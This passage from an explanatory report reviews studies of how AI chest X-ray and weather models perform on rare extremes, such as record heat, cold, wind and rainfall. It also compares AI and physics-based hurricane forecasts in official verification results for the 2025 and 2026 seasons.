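Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Beyond Diagnosis* (2026) by asking models directly. They laid a grid over each X-ray, named a disease that was present and asked for the square where it was most prominent. GPT-4 did well on diseases that always occur in the same place but struggled with those that can occur anywhere. A model can locate an enlarged heart from general knowledge of anatomy, but it has to use the image to locate a nodule.

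There is also no settled way to judge a heatmap. In the Hyderabad study, MAIRA-2's heatmaps overlapped more with the marked regions than MedGemma's did, but the two participating radiologists preferred MedGemma's, possibly because doctors also examine the area around an abnormality.

Instead of using heatmaps, Lotfinia and colleagues covered the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed between 17.5% and 33.5% of the correct answers from the three vision-language models that used the image. Radiologists who read X-rays covered in the same way also kept many of their correct answers, because the rest of the image often still contained evidence of the disease. One changed 38% of their correct answers and another only 13%.

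## AI weather models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind

There is far more evidence about the errors of AI weather models than about those of X-ray software. Averaged over a year and the whole globe, the errors of the best AI models are often smaller than those of physics-based models. But people most need a good forecast when the weather is worse than anything they have prepared for, and the past weather that AI models learn from includes few or no such days. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI models on about 250,000 records broken in a single year.

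Zhang and colleagues compared three older AI models, GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. All four are deterministic, meaning they give one forecast for each place and time. Many newer AI models are probabilistic and produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts that shows how likely each outcome is.

### What counts as a record

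The researchers divided the world's land, apart from Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in the ERA5 reanalysis from 1979 to 2017, the years most of the AI models had trained on. Any more extreme value in the test year, 2020, counted as a record. If a cell's highest August temperature was 41 °C, every August 2020 reading above 41 °C was a heat record. The threshold stayed the same after a record was broken, because the models did not learn from the weather of 2020 as it happened.

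By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A single event can produce many of these records. For example, a heatwave that puts 200 neighbouring cells above their records at five of the twice-daily readings counts as 1,000 heat records. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this repeated counting, which probably makes their margins of error too narrow. Their results were the same when they kept only the largest breach per cell and month, but this removes repeats over time, not across neighbouring cells.

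The definition also includes many temperatures that are ordinary in other places or months. A record for April may be a normal reading for the same grid cell in May, or for a hotter country on any day of the year. The model's training data may therefore have included temperatures similar to most of these records, even though they were new for their place and season.

### Better on average, worse on records

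Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi forecast temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models forecast wind more accurately than HRES at nearly all lead times. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors at almost all lead times. The gap was widest in the first few days and narrower beyond five days. The pattern was the same in 2018, when tropical Pacific conditions were quite different.

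Both results can be true because records are too rare to affect the average. Heat records made up about 0.09% of the temperature readings in the 2020 test. Take 10,000 invented forecasts, ten of them for record heat:

| | RMSE on 9,990 ordinary readings | RMSE on 10 records | Overall RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.0 °C | 3 °C | 2.00 °C |
| Model B | 1.8 °C | 6 °C | 1.81 °C |

Model B's errors on record-breaking events are twice as large as Model A's, yet its overall score is about 10% better. The two models would tie overall only if Model B's error on these events reached nearly 28 °C. In the chest X-ray studies, a good average likewise hid poor results on collapsed lungs without a drain.

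In the main comparison, the researchers scored the AI models against ERA5 and scored HRES against HRES-fc0, its own starting states. This is common practice, but it means that the AI models and HRES had different reference data. The researchers therefore repeated the test with operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather and scored all the models against HRES-fc0. HRES again did better on records. Changing the reference data greatly changed the number of records, possibly because HRES-fc0 is more detailed and smooths out fewer local peaks.

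| Records in 2020 | By ERA5 | By HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 162,751 | 170,136 |
| Cold | 32,991 | 109,155 |
| Wind | 53,345 | 338,235 |

### Errors that grow with the margin

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the records by how far each exceeded the old one. In forecasts made two days ahead, the AI models' errors grew almost linearly with this margin. Most of the error came from forecasts that were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones. For cold records, HRES's errors hardly changed with the margin, and it only slightly underestimated the largest heat and wind records.

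The researchers compare the AI models' behaviour to a soft cap, as though each forecast levelled off near the most extreme value in the local training data. If forecasts for a grid cell level off at about 40 °C, they will be about 1 °C too low on a 41 °C day and about 4 °C too low on a 44 °C day.

The AI models also predicted too few records, so they missed many that occurred. HRES predicted about the right number, though slightly too many heat records at short lead times. The AI models tended to be wrong about the same events, so consulting a second one catches fewer errors than a forecaster might expect.

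### The forecaster's dilemma

Testing forecasts only on the extremes that happened rewards forecasting extremes too often, a flaw known as the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose the local record is 40 °C and a certain weather pattern leads to 36 °C nine times in ten and 41 °C the tenth time, with no way to tell in advance which it will be. A model that forecasts 41 °C whenever the pattern appears looks perfect if only the record-breaking days are tested, although it is wrong nine times in ten.

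| | Forecast every time | RMSE over all ten days | Error on the record day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 36.5 °C (the average) | 1.5 °C | 4.5 °C |
| Forecaster B | 41 °C | 4.7 °C | 0 °C |

Forecaster B wins on the record day but raises nine false alarms for every correct warning.

Zhang and colleagues found that HRES's overall errors were similar in size to the AI models', so it was not simply forecasting extremes all the time. They also shifted each model's forecasts up or down to compare precision (positive predictive value), the share of forecast records that occurred, with recall (sensitivity), the share of actual records that were forecast. At the same recall, HRES had higher precision than GraphCast, so it raised fewer false alarms.

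In their most direct check, they selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, using the occasions when both HRES and the operational GraphCast forecast a record, whether or not one followed. HRES was still more accurate. Forecaster B would do badly on this test. However, the test covers far fewer cases and leaves out every record that GraphCast failed to forecast.

These checks make it unlikely that HRES scored better only by over-forecasting. The choice of reference dataset is a harder problem. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) re-examined the deterministic forecasts for 2020 and found that changing only the reference dataset could reverse the ranking of the models.

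### Smoothing or a failure to extrapolate

Zhang and colleagues think the AI models fail to extrapolate beyond the range of their training data. A physics-based model uses the same equations at 45 °C as at 35 °C, but a neural network has only learned which weather states followed which in the past, and those patterns may not hold outside that range.

Training on squared error encourages smoothing, which could produce much the same errors. Smoothing pulls a forecast towards the average of all the outcomes that could follow. Forecaster A gives that average, so it never forecasts a record, even though it knows the odds perfectly and has no trouble with extrapolation. If the same pattern occasionally led to 44 °C, the average would barely change, and the forecast would be about 7 degrees short on those days instead of 4.5. Errors that grow with the margin therefore don't prove that there is a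 cap. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that even an ideal forecast of the average would show this growth if researchers selected increasingly extreme outcomes.

HRES is a single run of the physics-based model and follows one possible course of the weather, so it does not smooth in this way. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that comparing it with a forecast of the average is unfair. They compared HRES with the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat records in 2022. HRES was warmer for more than 80% of the records, and its error was much smaller. Both forecasts come from physical equations, so a failure to extrapolate cannot explain this gap.

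Part of that gap came from ordinary bias, already visible in past forecasts, rather than from averaging. Correcting for this bias with a standard statistical method reduced the ensemble average's error on records from 2.8–4.1 °C to roughly 1.4–2.9 °C.

Zhang and colleagues' test also suggests smoothing. GraphCast's developers gave the operational version extra training on HRES-fc0 data from 2016 to 2021, which includes the test years, 2018 and 2020. The model had therefore trained on the records from those years, in the same dataset that the researchers used to score it, but HRES still did better. If a model also underestimates events that it trained on, extrapolation is unlikely to be the only problem.

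The evidence is mixed on whether smoothing alone explains AI models' errors on extremes. Shifting GraphCast's forecasts upwards did not bring its precision and recall close to those of HRES, as it should have if the forecasts were merely too muted. However, Van Velthoven and colleagues cite work by Biegert and others, who recalibrated AI forecasts and HRES in the same way and found that the AI forecasts often contained more information about extremes. Separating the effect of smoothing from that of the training data requires changing only what a model has seen in training.

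### Training without strong storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that takes fairly little compute to train. They did this to create artificial gray swans, which are events that are physically possible but absent from the historical record. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms.

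The researchers trained one version of the model on all the data from 1979 to 2015. For a second version, they removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa, which excluded roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5. This removed a quarter of the data, so they trained a third version with the same amount removed at random but the strong storms left in. They trained each version five times from different random settings and tested it on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that count as Category 5 in ERA5, with central pressures below 970 hPa.

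The versions trained on strong storms forecast the new ones fairly well, though they generally made them a little too weak, while the version trained without strong storms failed. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the forecasts from the versions trained on strong storms had the central pressure falling below 970 hPa. Every forecast from the other version had the storm weakening at first, and none had the pressure falling below 980 hPa within five days. Even when the researchers started this version from an already strong storm, it forecast weakening towards the range of its training data.

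Smoothing cannot explain the difference, because all the versions had the same design and training method. The smaller amount of data cannot explain it either, because removing data at random did no harm. This is the clearest evidence that an AI weather model can fail to extrapolate, but it comes from one older model and one kind of storm. The jump from Category 2 to Category 5 is also larger than the margin by which temperature records are typically broken.

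Common tests did not reveal the failure. The version trained without strong storms was about as good as the others at forecasting global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong ones. A weather service that looked only at these scores would not have known that the model would forecast a catastrophic hurricane as a moderate one.

The researchers also trained versions of the model with strong storms from only one ocean left out of the training data. The version without strong storms from the western Pacific still forecast Category 5 storms there, less well than the full model but much better than the version trained without strong storms from any ocean. The same was true of the North Atlantic. The model could therefore apply what it learned about strong storms in one ocean to another. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help, although their pressures were just as low. They form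 differently, from contrasts between warm and cold air, and have a different relationship between wind and pressure.

### The Dubai rainfall of April 2024

AI models correctly forecast the unprecedented rainfall that flooded Dubai in April 2024, possibly because they had learned from other regions. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a 100 km by 100 km box around the city reached 60 mm in 12 hours, nearly double the previous maximum of 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such rainfall occurs there about once in 150 years, with a very wide margin of uncertainty.

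GraphCast and AIFS each forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead, and GraphCast forecast over 40 mm eight days ahead. With a soft cap at the local maximum, both models would have forecast only about 33 mm. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm quite accurately, so the case shows that AI models can forecast a local record but doesn't show an advantage over physics-based models.

Similar storms with as much rain or more had occurred elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere during the training period, the heaviest with 126 mm in 12 hours. To test whether GraphCast had relied on them, the researchers altered its 2008–2017 training data outside the Dubai area so that no similar storm there had more than 30 mm in 12 hours. They then trained the model further on the altered data. Its rainfall forecast for the 2024 storm dropped to slightly over 30 mm, while its forecasts of wind and pressure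 remained good.

The researchers call this translocation, which means learning about an event from stronger examples in other places, as opposed to extrapolating from weaker ones. The experiment shows convincingly that distant storms influenced the forecast for Dubai. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast cannot extrapolate, because the altered data both withheld examples of heavy rain and taught the model that even powerful storms produce no more than 30 mm. Sun and colleagues accept that some extrapolation remains possible.

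Fuxi's forecasts for the same storm illustrate smoothing. Five days ahead, it forecast only about 25 mm. One day ahead, it forecast 44 mm, well above the old local maximum. If the event's rarity had been the main problem, the one-day forecast should have failed too. The five-day shortfall came largely from Fuxi's tendency to blur small features as the lead time increases. Its developers had trained it to keep errors low many days ahead, which encourages this blurring.

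GraphCast also underpredicted heavy rain even when its training data included wetter storms of the same type. For the five wettest comparable storms in the test years, each with at least 90 mm of rain in 12 hours, its five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm. Its success in Dubai therefore doesn't mean that it forecasts heavy rain well in general.

Translocation also makes the soft cap in Zhang and colleagues' results harder to explain. Most temperatures that set a heat record for one grid cell and month appear many times elsewhere in the training data. If the model can use those examples, a shortage of hot days in the local data does not fully explain the underestimates, and smoothing becomes a more likely cause. But whether a model can learn about Siberian heatwaves from desert ones depends on how similar their causes are, and nobody has yet tested this for heat as Sun and colleagues did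 for cyclones.

### Colder and warmer climates

Climate change shifts conditions everywhere, unlike a record, which is local and brief. Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, tested AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather on this distribution shift. They ran a ten-day forecast from each day of three years: 2023; 1955, which was about 1.4 °C colder; and a simulated 2049, about 1.5 °C warmer than 2023.

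The models remained skilful in all three climates. Their temperature errors were about as large in 2049 as in 2023, and somewhat larger in 1955. If the models had failed to extrapolate as soon as conditions became unfamiliar, their forecasts would have been far worse.

The forecasts drifted towards the climate of the training data. GraphCast and AIFS forecasts starting from 1955 warmed by 0.3 °C over ten days. Starting from 2049, AIFS forecasts cooled by 0.04 °C a day and Pangu-Weather forecasts by 0.07 °C a day, although Pangu-Weather forecasts also cooled by 0.03 °C a day in 2023. The global average in GraphCast's 2049 forecasts stayed level because cooling over land offset warming over tropical oceans. The drift over land was largest in many of the places where the simulated climate had changed most.

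A drift of a few tenths of a degree hardly matters for a ten-day forecast, but it would if someone ran the model for decades to study the climate. Poor extrapolation does not cause all of the drift. The models receive no information about sea ice, for example, so they cooled the air over parts of the Southern Ocean where the simulated ice had melted.

Rackow and colleagues' results don't conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues. The average day in 2049 is only slightly warmer than one in 2023, and most of its weather lies well within the range of past weather, so a global average over such days reveals little about the hottest ones. The simulated year also came from a model related to the physics-based one that supplied some of the training data for AIFS and GraphCast, which may have made it easier for them to forecast than the real 2049 will be.

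### Ensemble models on records

Probabilistic models such as Google DeepMind's GenCast and WeatherNext 2 avoid much of the smoothing because they produce an ensemble of possible forecasts rather than a single average. If five of an ensemble's 50 forecasts exceed the local record, the estimated chance of a record is 10%.

Researchers can grade such forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if a record occurred and 0 if not, and lower scores are better. In the invented example above, Forecaster B in effect gives a record a 100% chance every time and scores 0.90. A forecaster who gives it a 10% chance every time scores 0.09. The Brier score avoids the forecaster's dilemma because it includes days without a record.

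Two preprints from October 2026 found that probabilistic models do not have similar trouble with heat records. Zhang and colleagues had expected that they would, since they learn from the same ERA5 data. Wessel and colleagues compared WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat records over land in 2022. They also tested that ensemble after a standard statistical correction, because weather services seldom publish raw output.

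| Forecast | Share of records hotter than every member | Improvement in Brier score for records, 3 days ahead | Records observed for each one forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble, raw | 39–45% | (baseline) | 1.48 |
| ECMWF ensemble, corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| GenCast | 11–21% | 21% | 0.94–0.96 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | about 0.97 |

For about four records in ten, no member of the raw physics-based ensemble was hot enough. The AI ensembles missed between one in eleven and one in five in this way, depending on the lead time. Statistical correction of the physics-based ensemble reduced its misses to a similar rate but made it forecast too many records. The AI models gave the most trustworthy probabilities, and weather station observations supported the results.

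The test was easier for WeatherNext 2 than it looks. Wessel and colleagues defined records relative to the years up to 2017, as Zhang and colleagues had done. But according to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the version of WeatherNext 2 that produced the public forecasts for 2022 had trained on data up to 2021. Some of the 2022 "records" may therefore have been within the range of values in its training data.

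Van Velthoven and colleagues closed this gap by defining records by the years 1979 to 2021. They also raised the bar in steps, setting each threshold at

old record + *k* × *s*

where *s* is the typical year-to-year variation in that month's maximum for the cell. If the old record is 40 °C and *s* is 1.5 °C, a *k* of 2 counts only temperatures above 43 °C. If AI models had a soft cap, their advantage should shrink as *k* grows.

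Four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2 and a small version of GenCast, did better than ECMWF's ensemble on heat and cold records at almost every lead time and threshold. Their advantage on heat grew with *k*. Some of that advantage came from raising fewer false alarms, because ECMWF's ensemble forecast too many extreme heat records. On wind, the AI ensembles' advantage shrank at higher thresholds and longer lead times.

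Wessel and colleagues found that the raw ECMWF ensemble predicted too few heat records. Their study and the one by Van Velthoven and colleagues used different references, thresholds and grids, and it is not yet clear which of these differences explains their disagreement. Van Velthoven and colleagues used a coarse grid, with cells about 165 km across at the equator, which averages out many local peaks. Each study covers a single year.

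*Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts* (2026) used an AI model to generate 7,424 versions of the summer of 2023. The hottest exceeded both the observed temperatures and those in a conventional physics-based ensemble. This is also evidence against a hard ceiling on the temperatures AI models can produce, but nobody can check whether the simulated summers were realistic, because they never happened, and a larger ensemble will usually contain more extreme members.

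The newer results weaken the general claim that AI models cannot forecast records, at least for local heat. The older deterministic models' forecasts still fall short on record-breaking days, whether the cause is smoothing or trouble extrapolating. The newer results also don't cover events stronger than any comparable one in the global training data, the kind that Sun and colleagues' altered FourCastNet failed to forecast.

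### Weak winds in the training data

AI models can also underestimate extreme wind because of their training data. ERA5 understates the strongest winds in tropical cyclones, so a model that reproduces it faithfully will too. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested probabilistic models on past cyclones, including the operational GenCast and FGN, the model design behind WeatherNext 2. For the storms of 2025, both placed the strongest winds more accurately than ECMWF's ensemble, but they underestimated peak winds in the first days of the forecast, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference.

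Both AI models received extra training on HRES-fc0, which has stronger winds than ERA5. Their wind speeds still stayed close to ERA5's, so the extra training had not fully removed the bias from their initial training.

### Proposed remedies

These failures have different causes and need different remedies. Probabilistic training addresses smoothing and has had the best results so far, for example on the heat records of 2022. Giving more weight to events that are scarce in the training data may help models forecast them, but Sun and colleagues note in their cyclone study that this cannot help with events missing from the data altogether.

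Zhang and colleagues suggest adding simulated extremes from physics-based climate models to the training data. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) shows one way to create extreme storms. Hakim and Agrawal made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, until the simulated storm followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They propose using such storms for training but have not shown that a model trained on them forecasts real extremes better.

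Researchers also often suggest building physical laws into AI models, but the cyclone experiment gives some reason to doubt that this would help. Near the centre of a storm, FourCastNet's winds and pressures did not balance as physics requires, and the imbalance was about as large in the version trained on strong storms as in the version trained without them. The second version seems to have failed where the first succeeded because it lacked examples of strong storms, rather than because it lacked physical laws.

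Better data have already helped with wind. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones. Its developers added a database of cyclones to the usual atmospheric data and report that the model forecasts intensity better than specialised physics-based models, including in live use since June 2025. Until similar evidence exists for other extremes, Zhang and colleagues' advice to run physics-based and AI models side by side is sensible, particularly for wind.

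## AI hurricane forecasts in the 2025 and 2026 seasons

Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones has the best record in live use of any AI weather model. Its developers reported that it forecast intensity better than specialised physics-based models. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC), which issues the official forecasts for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, began using it in 2025. When Hurricane Isaias approached the US Gulf Coast in October 2026, NHC forecasters trusted the model over the main physics-based ones, and it correctly predicted where the storm would come ashore. It was less accurate about the storm's strength, which has generally been harder for AI models to forecast.

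### Track and intensity

During a storm, NHC issues a forecast every six hours, covering up to five days ahead. The forecast gives the storm's track (the path of its centre) and its intensity (its maximum sustained wind). After the season, NHC compares each forecast with the "best track", a reconstruction of what the storm did. Track error is the distance between the forecast and actual positions, in nautical miles (1.85 km each). Intensity error is the difference in wind speed, in knots (1.85 km/h each).

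Large air currents steer a hurricane, and a global model with a 28 km grid represents them well. Intensity depends on much smaller processes around the storm's core, where the strongest winds blow in a narrow ring around the eye. A coarse grid averages these winds with weaker ones nearby. If the wind is 130 knots in a quarter of a grid cell and 70 knots in the rest, the average is 85 knots, and a network trained on such data learns to predict 85. The error therefore comes from the reference data, as it did for X-ray classifiers trained on faulty labels, and would exist even without distribution shift.

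Finer data would help, but little is available. Kieu, an atmospheric scientist at Indiana University, explains in *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity* that satellites and other instruments capture only part of a storm's three-dimensional structure. Tiny disturbances in the storm can also grow quickly, which may limit how far ahead anyone can forecast intensity. Kieu recommends forecasting a range of intensities with probabilities instead of a single number.

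DeepMind added a database of nearly 5,000 past cyclones to its training data, so the model learned from estimates of each storm's actual peak wind as well as from blurred grid values. NHC director Michael Brennan, quoted in KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*, thinks this is one reason the model forecasts intensity better than earlier AI models.

According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), it is still unclear how the model produces such accurate intensity forecasts from 28 km data. Two other projects suggest that coarse data contain more information about a storm's strength than their wind speeds indicate:

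- Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-TC*, added a simple correction to the single-forecast version of ECMWF's AI model. The original dramatically underestimated intensity, but the corrected version is competitive with the best operational forecasts, even for storms that strengthen rapidly.
- Wang and Chen (2026), in *TC-Next*, trained a separate network to estimate a storm's position and strength from general weather forecasts and satellite images. They applied it to DeepMind's forecasts for the western Pacific in 2025. Its average intensity error up to a day ahead was lower than that of DeepMind's own storm predictions.

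### From trials to official forecasts

NHC tested AI models with its partners before forecasters could use them for operational decisions. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* reports that NHC operations chief Dan Brown told AFP this use began in late June 2025. In 2026, NHC added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids, which combine the forecasts of several models. NHC also uses AI models from ECMWF and the US National Weather Service.

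DeepMind's model produced 50 forecasts at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. A larger ensemble is useful for rare outcomes. If an outcome has a 1% chance, 50 independent forecasts have about a 60% chance of all missing it, while 1,000 will include it about ten times on average. A larger ensemble helps only if the forecasts vary realistically, and Chalumeau and colleagues still see limitations in the spread of AI ensembles.

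Google DeepMind published its results in *Nature* in August 2026. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its model's three-day forecasts of track and intensity were about as good as other leading models' two-day forecasts. The company equates this extra day with roughly a decade of progress in forecasting.

The developers ran that test themselves on past storms. The 2025 season was a stronger test because the model had to forecast storms before anyone knew what they would do.

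### The official results for 2025

The tables show average errors from NHC's official review, *Forecast Verification Report* by Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026). Within each column, every forecast covers the same storms and times. HCCA is a consensus forecast that weights models by their past performance and corrects their known biases. The baseline is a simple statistical forecast based on past storms and the current storm's recent behaviour.

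| Track error, nautical miles | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 3 days | Eastern Pacific, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 66.5 | 173.1 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
| NHC official forecast | 81.4 | 168.5 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| HCCA | 87.4 | 162.4 | 57.3 | 121.3 |
| ECMWF, physics-based | 102.7 | 174.5 | 71.0 | 136.1 |
| GFS, the US physics-based model | 128.6 | 362.3 | 78.2 | 159.1 |
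| Baseline | 293.5 | 428.8 | 230.9 | 403.7 |
| Number of forecasts | 103 | 59 | 87 | 49 |

These figures replace a preliminary comparison that circulated widely in late 2025. In *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*, Jacobs reported calculations by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami that put the five-day Atlantic error at 165 nautical miles for DeepMind and 360 for the GFS. The official numbers differ only slightly, but the preliminary comparison left out ECMWF's physics-based model, which did about as well as DeepMind's at five days. The twofold gap is therefore due as much to the GFS's poor season as to AI.

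DeepMind's advantage was clearer at shorter lead times. Its three-day track error in the Atlantic was 35% lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based model and 18% lower than that of NHC's official forecast. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind also beat NHC by 22% at five days.

| Intensity error, knots | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 3 days | Eastern Pacific, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
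| DeepMind | 14.6 | 21.9 | 12.9 | 16.7 |
| NHC official forecast | 14.6 | 20.4 | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| HCCA | 17.7 | 21.3 | 11.3 | 14.1 |
| HAFS-A, a regional physics-based hurricane model | 16.2 | 21.8 | 13.8 | 12.0 |
| GFS | 25.8 | 32.2 | 17.1 | 18.5 |
| ECMWF, physics-based | 29.6 | 35.3 | 20.3 | 26.0 |
| Baseline | 31.0 | 37.3 | 19.3 | 24.3 |

For intensity, DeepMind's model roughly matched NHC in the Atlantic but did worse in the eastern Pacific, which is still impressive for a coarse global model in its first season. In the official table, it beat NHC's Atlantic intensity forecast at only three of eight lead times and tied it at one, although Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that it was ahead at most of them.

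Poor intensity forecasts are not unique to AI. ECMWF's physics-based model was barely better than the baseline on intensity in the Atlantic and worse than it in the eastern Pacific. Meteorologist Michael Lowry writes in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that ECMWF's AI model also did worse than a simple climatology on intensity in 2025, although its track forecasts were about as good as DeepMind's. In August 2026, ECMWF introduced the correction that Allen and colleagues describe. In tests on 2025 storms, it cut the error by a factor of three, but the correction did not yet apply to the AI ensembles that professional forecasters rely on more.

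John Cangialosi and Jonathan Martinez, who are listed first on NHC's review, also co-wrote DeepMind's *Nature* paper. They score every model and NHC's own forecasts by the same long-standing rules. This leaves little room for favouritism, but an outside check is still useful. Chalumeau and colleagues, who work at the insurer AXA and French research institutes, compared FGN, the design behind DeepMind's model, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. FGN scored better on location in 90% of the 2025 storms they evaluated.

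### What one season can establish

The Atlantic had 13 named storms in 2025, and five became hurricanes. The 59 five-day forecasts in the track table are not independent tests, because NHC issues a new forecast every six hours. A ten-day storm produces 21 five-day forecasts that depend on much the same weather, so three long-lived storms could account for nearly the whole sample. The comparison also omits the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, because DeepMind's model was not yet available.

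A season this small provides too little data to determine which model is better when their errors are 173 and 175 nautical miles. Large differences that recur in both oceans, such as DeepMind's lead over the GFS on track, are more convincing. Lowry reports preliminary figures from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, for 2026 storms up to 6 September. DeepMind's model again had the lowest track errors, as much as 30% below NHC's at five days. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as NHC's, but HCCA's were better.

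Some seasons are also harder to forecast than others. NHC therefore measures skill, the percentage by which a forecast's error is lower than the baseline's:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

Across all Atlantic storms in 2025, NHC's average five-day intensity error was 20.4 knots, 50% above its average for the previous five years. But the storms were also harder to forecast, as the baseline's error was 37.8 knots, 90% above its own average. NHC's skill was therefore 46%, compared with 32% over the previous five years.

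Two other things complicate the comparison between DeepMind and NHC. NHC's forecasters could see DeepMind's output, so the comparison isn't between AI and people working without it. DeepMind also updates its model often, which can improve forecasts quickly but leaves each version with a short record. It put WeatherNext 2 into operation in October 2025 and had WeatherNext 3 running by September 2026.

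### Melissa and Polo

Rapid intensification is a rise in maximum wind speed of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. It is dangerous near land because people may have prepared for a much weaker storm. In October 2025, Hurricane Melissa gained 55 knots in 24 hours. It hit Jamaica on the 28th with winds of 160 knots, well into Category 5, the highest hurricane category, and killed 45 people there and 43 in Haiti.

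The models disagreed widely about Melissa's track at first, because the currents steering it were weak. Reinhart, in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, a review by an NHC forecaster, describes how the official forecast developed:

- Five days before landfall, Melissa was a 40-knot tropical storm. NHC forecast a 125-knot Category 4 hurricane over western Jamaica.
- Four days before landfall, its forecast of the storm's position was only 11 nautical miles off.
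- Nearly three days before landfall, it forecast that Melissa would hit Jamaica at Category 5.

NHC forecaster Philippe Papin, quoted in Goraka's *Google DeepMind's AI Model Advances Hurricane Forecasting*, noted at one stage that about 40 of the DeepMind model's 50 forecasts showed Hurricane Melissa reaching Category 5. He did not yet forecast that intensity himself because the track was still uncertain. When NHC did forecast Category 5, Melissa was still a Category 1 hurricane with 80 mph winds. KSL reports that the forecasters relied largely on DeepMind's model.

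The forecasters did more than copy DeepMind's model, however. According to Reinhart, DeepMind's track forecasts were as good as NHC's or slightly better, and considerably better than those of any other individual model. On intensity, NHC had smaller errors than every model and consensus aid up to four days ahead. Melissa is evidence that an AI model can help forecast an exceptionally strong storm. It is not evidence that a model could do so without strong storms in its training data, which the FourCastNet version in the previous section lacked.

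Hurricane Polo strengthened even faster off Mexico's Pacific coast in September 2026, from a tropical storm to Category 5 in 24 hours. Its winds reached 180 mph, or about 156 knots. Kieu uses Polo to illustrate why rapid intensification is difficult for AI, but he doesn't compare the storm with any model's forecast. Rapid strengthening doesn't by itself show that a forecast failed, since NHC had forecast Melissa's days ahead. Brennan told CNN in October that DeepMind's model had accurately anticipated the intensity of many Pacific storms in 2026, but he didn't mention Polo in the published remarks. Judging the Polo forecasts requires comparing each model's predictions from before 21 September with the winds that followed.

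### Isaias

Isaias was the first Atlantic hurricane of 2026. In its first advisory, on 6 October, NHC followed DeepMind's model and forecast a Category 2 hurricane. Many physics-based models were changing their projections at the time and generally forecast a weaker storm on a different track. Isaias reached Category 3, weakened near the coast and made landfall near Destin, Florida, on the night of 9 October as a Category 2. Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026) reports at least four deaths.

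The most detailed comparison so far is a preliminary analysis by HurriLab, a weather technology company in North Carolina. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the physics-based ECMWF and GFS ensembles forecast landfall too far west, nearer to Louisiana or Mississippi, and at least 24 hours too late. Their track errors were more than double the five-year average. DeepMind's model forecast the time of landfall three days ahead to within a few hours, and it came closest to the actual location.

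HurriLab ranked the ensembles by fair energy score, where lower is better. An energy score is the average distance between an ensemble's forecasts and the storm's actual position, minus half the average distance between the forecasts themselves. If two forecasts are both 100 km from the storm and in the same place, the score is 100. If they are on opposite sides of the storm, 200 km apart, the score is 0, because their spread correctly reflected the uncertainty. The fair version adjusts for ensembles of different sizes.

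DeepMind's versions scored best on track forecasts by a clear margin, followed by the AI ensembles based on the ECMWF and GFS systems. The physics-based ensembles were a distant third.

Wallace Hogsett, HurriLab's founder, previously led the introduction of AI models at NHC and also co-authored DeepMind's paper. His connection to the model is a reason to wait for NHC's official verification, although small corrections to the best track would hardly change a 24-hour error in landfall time.

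NHC forecasters had followed DeepMind's model on Isaias's track, but Brennan says their intensity forecasts for the storm were 20–40% more accurate than the model's.

### Forecasts that change from one run to the next

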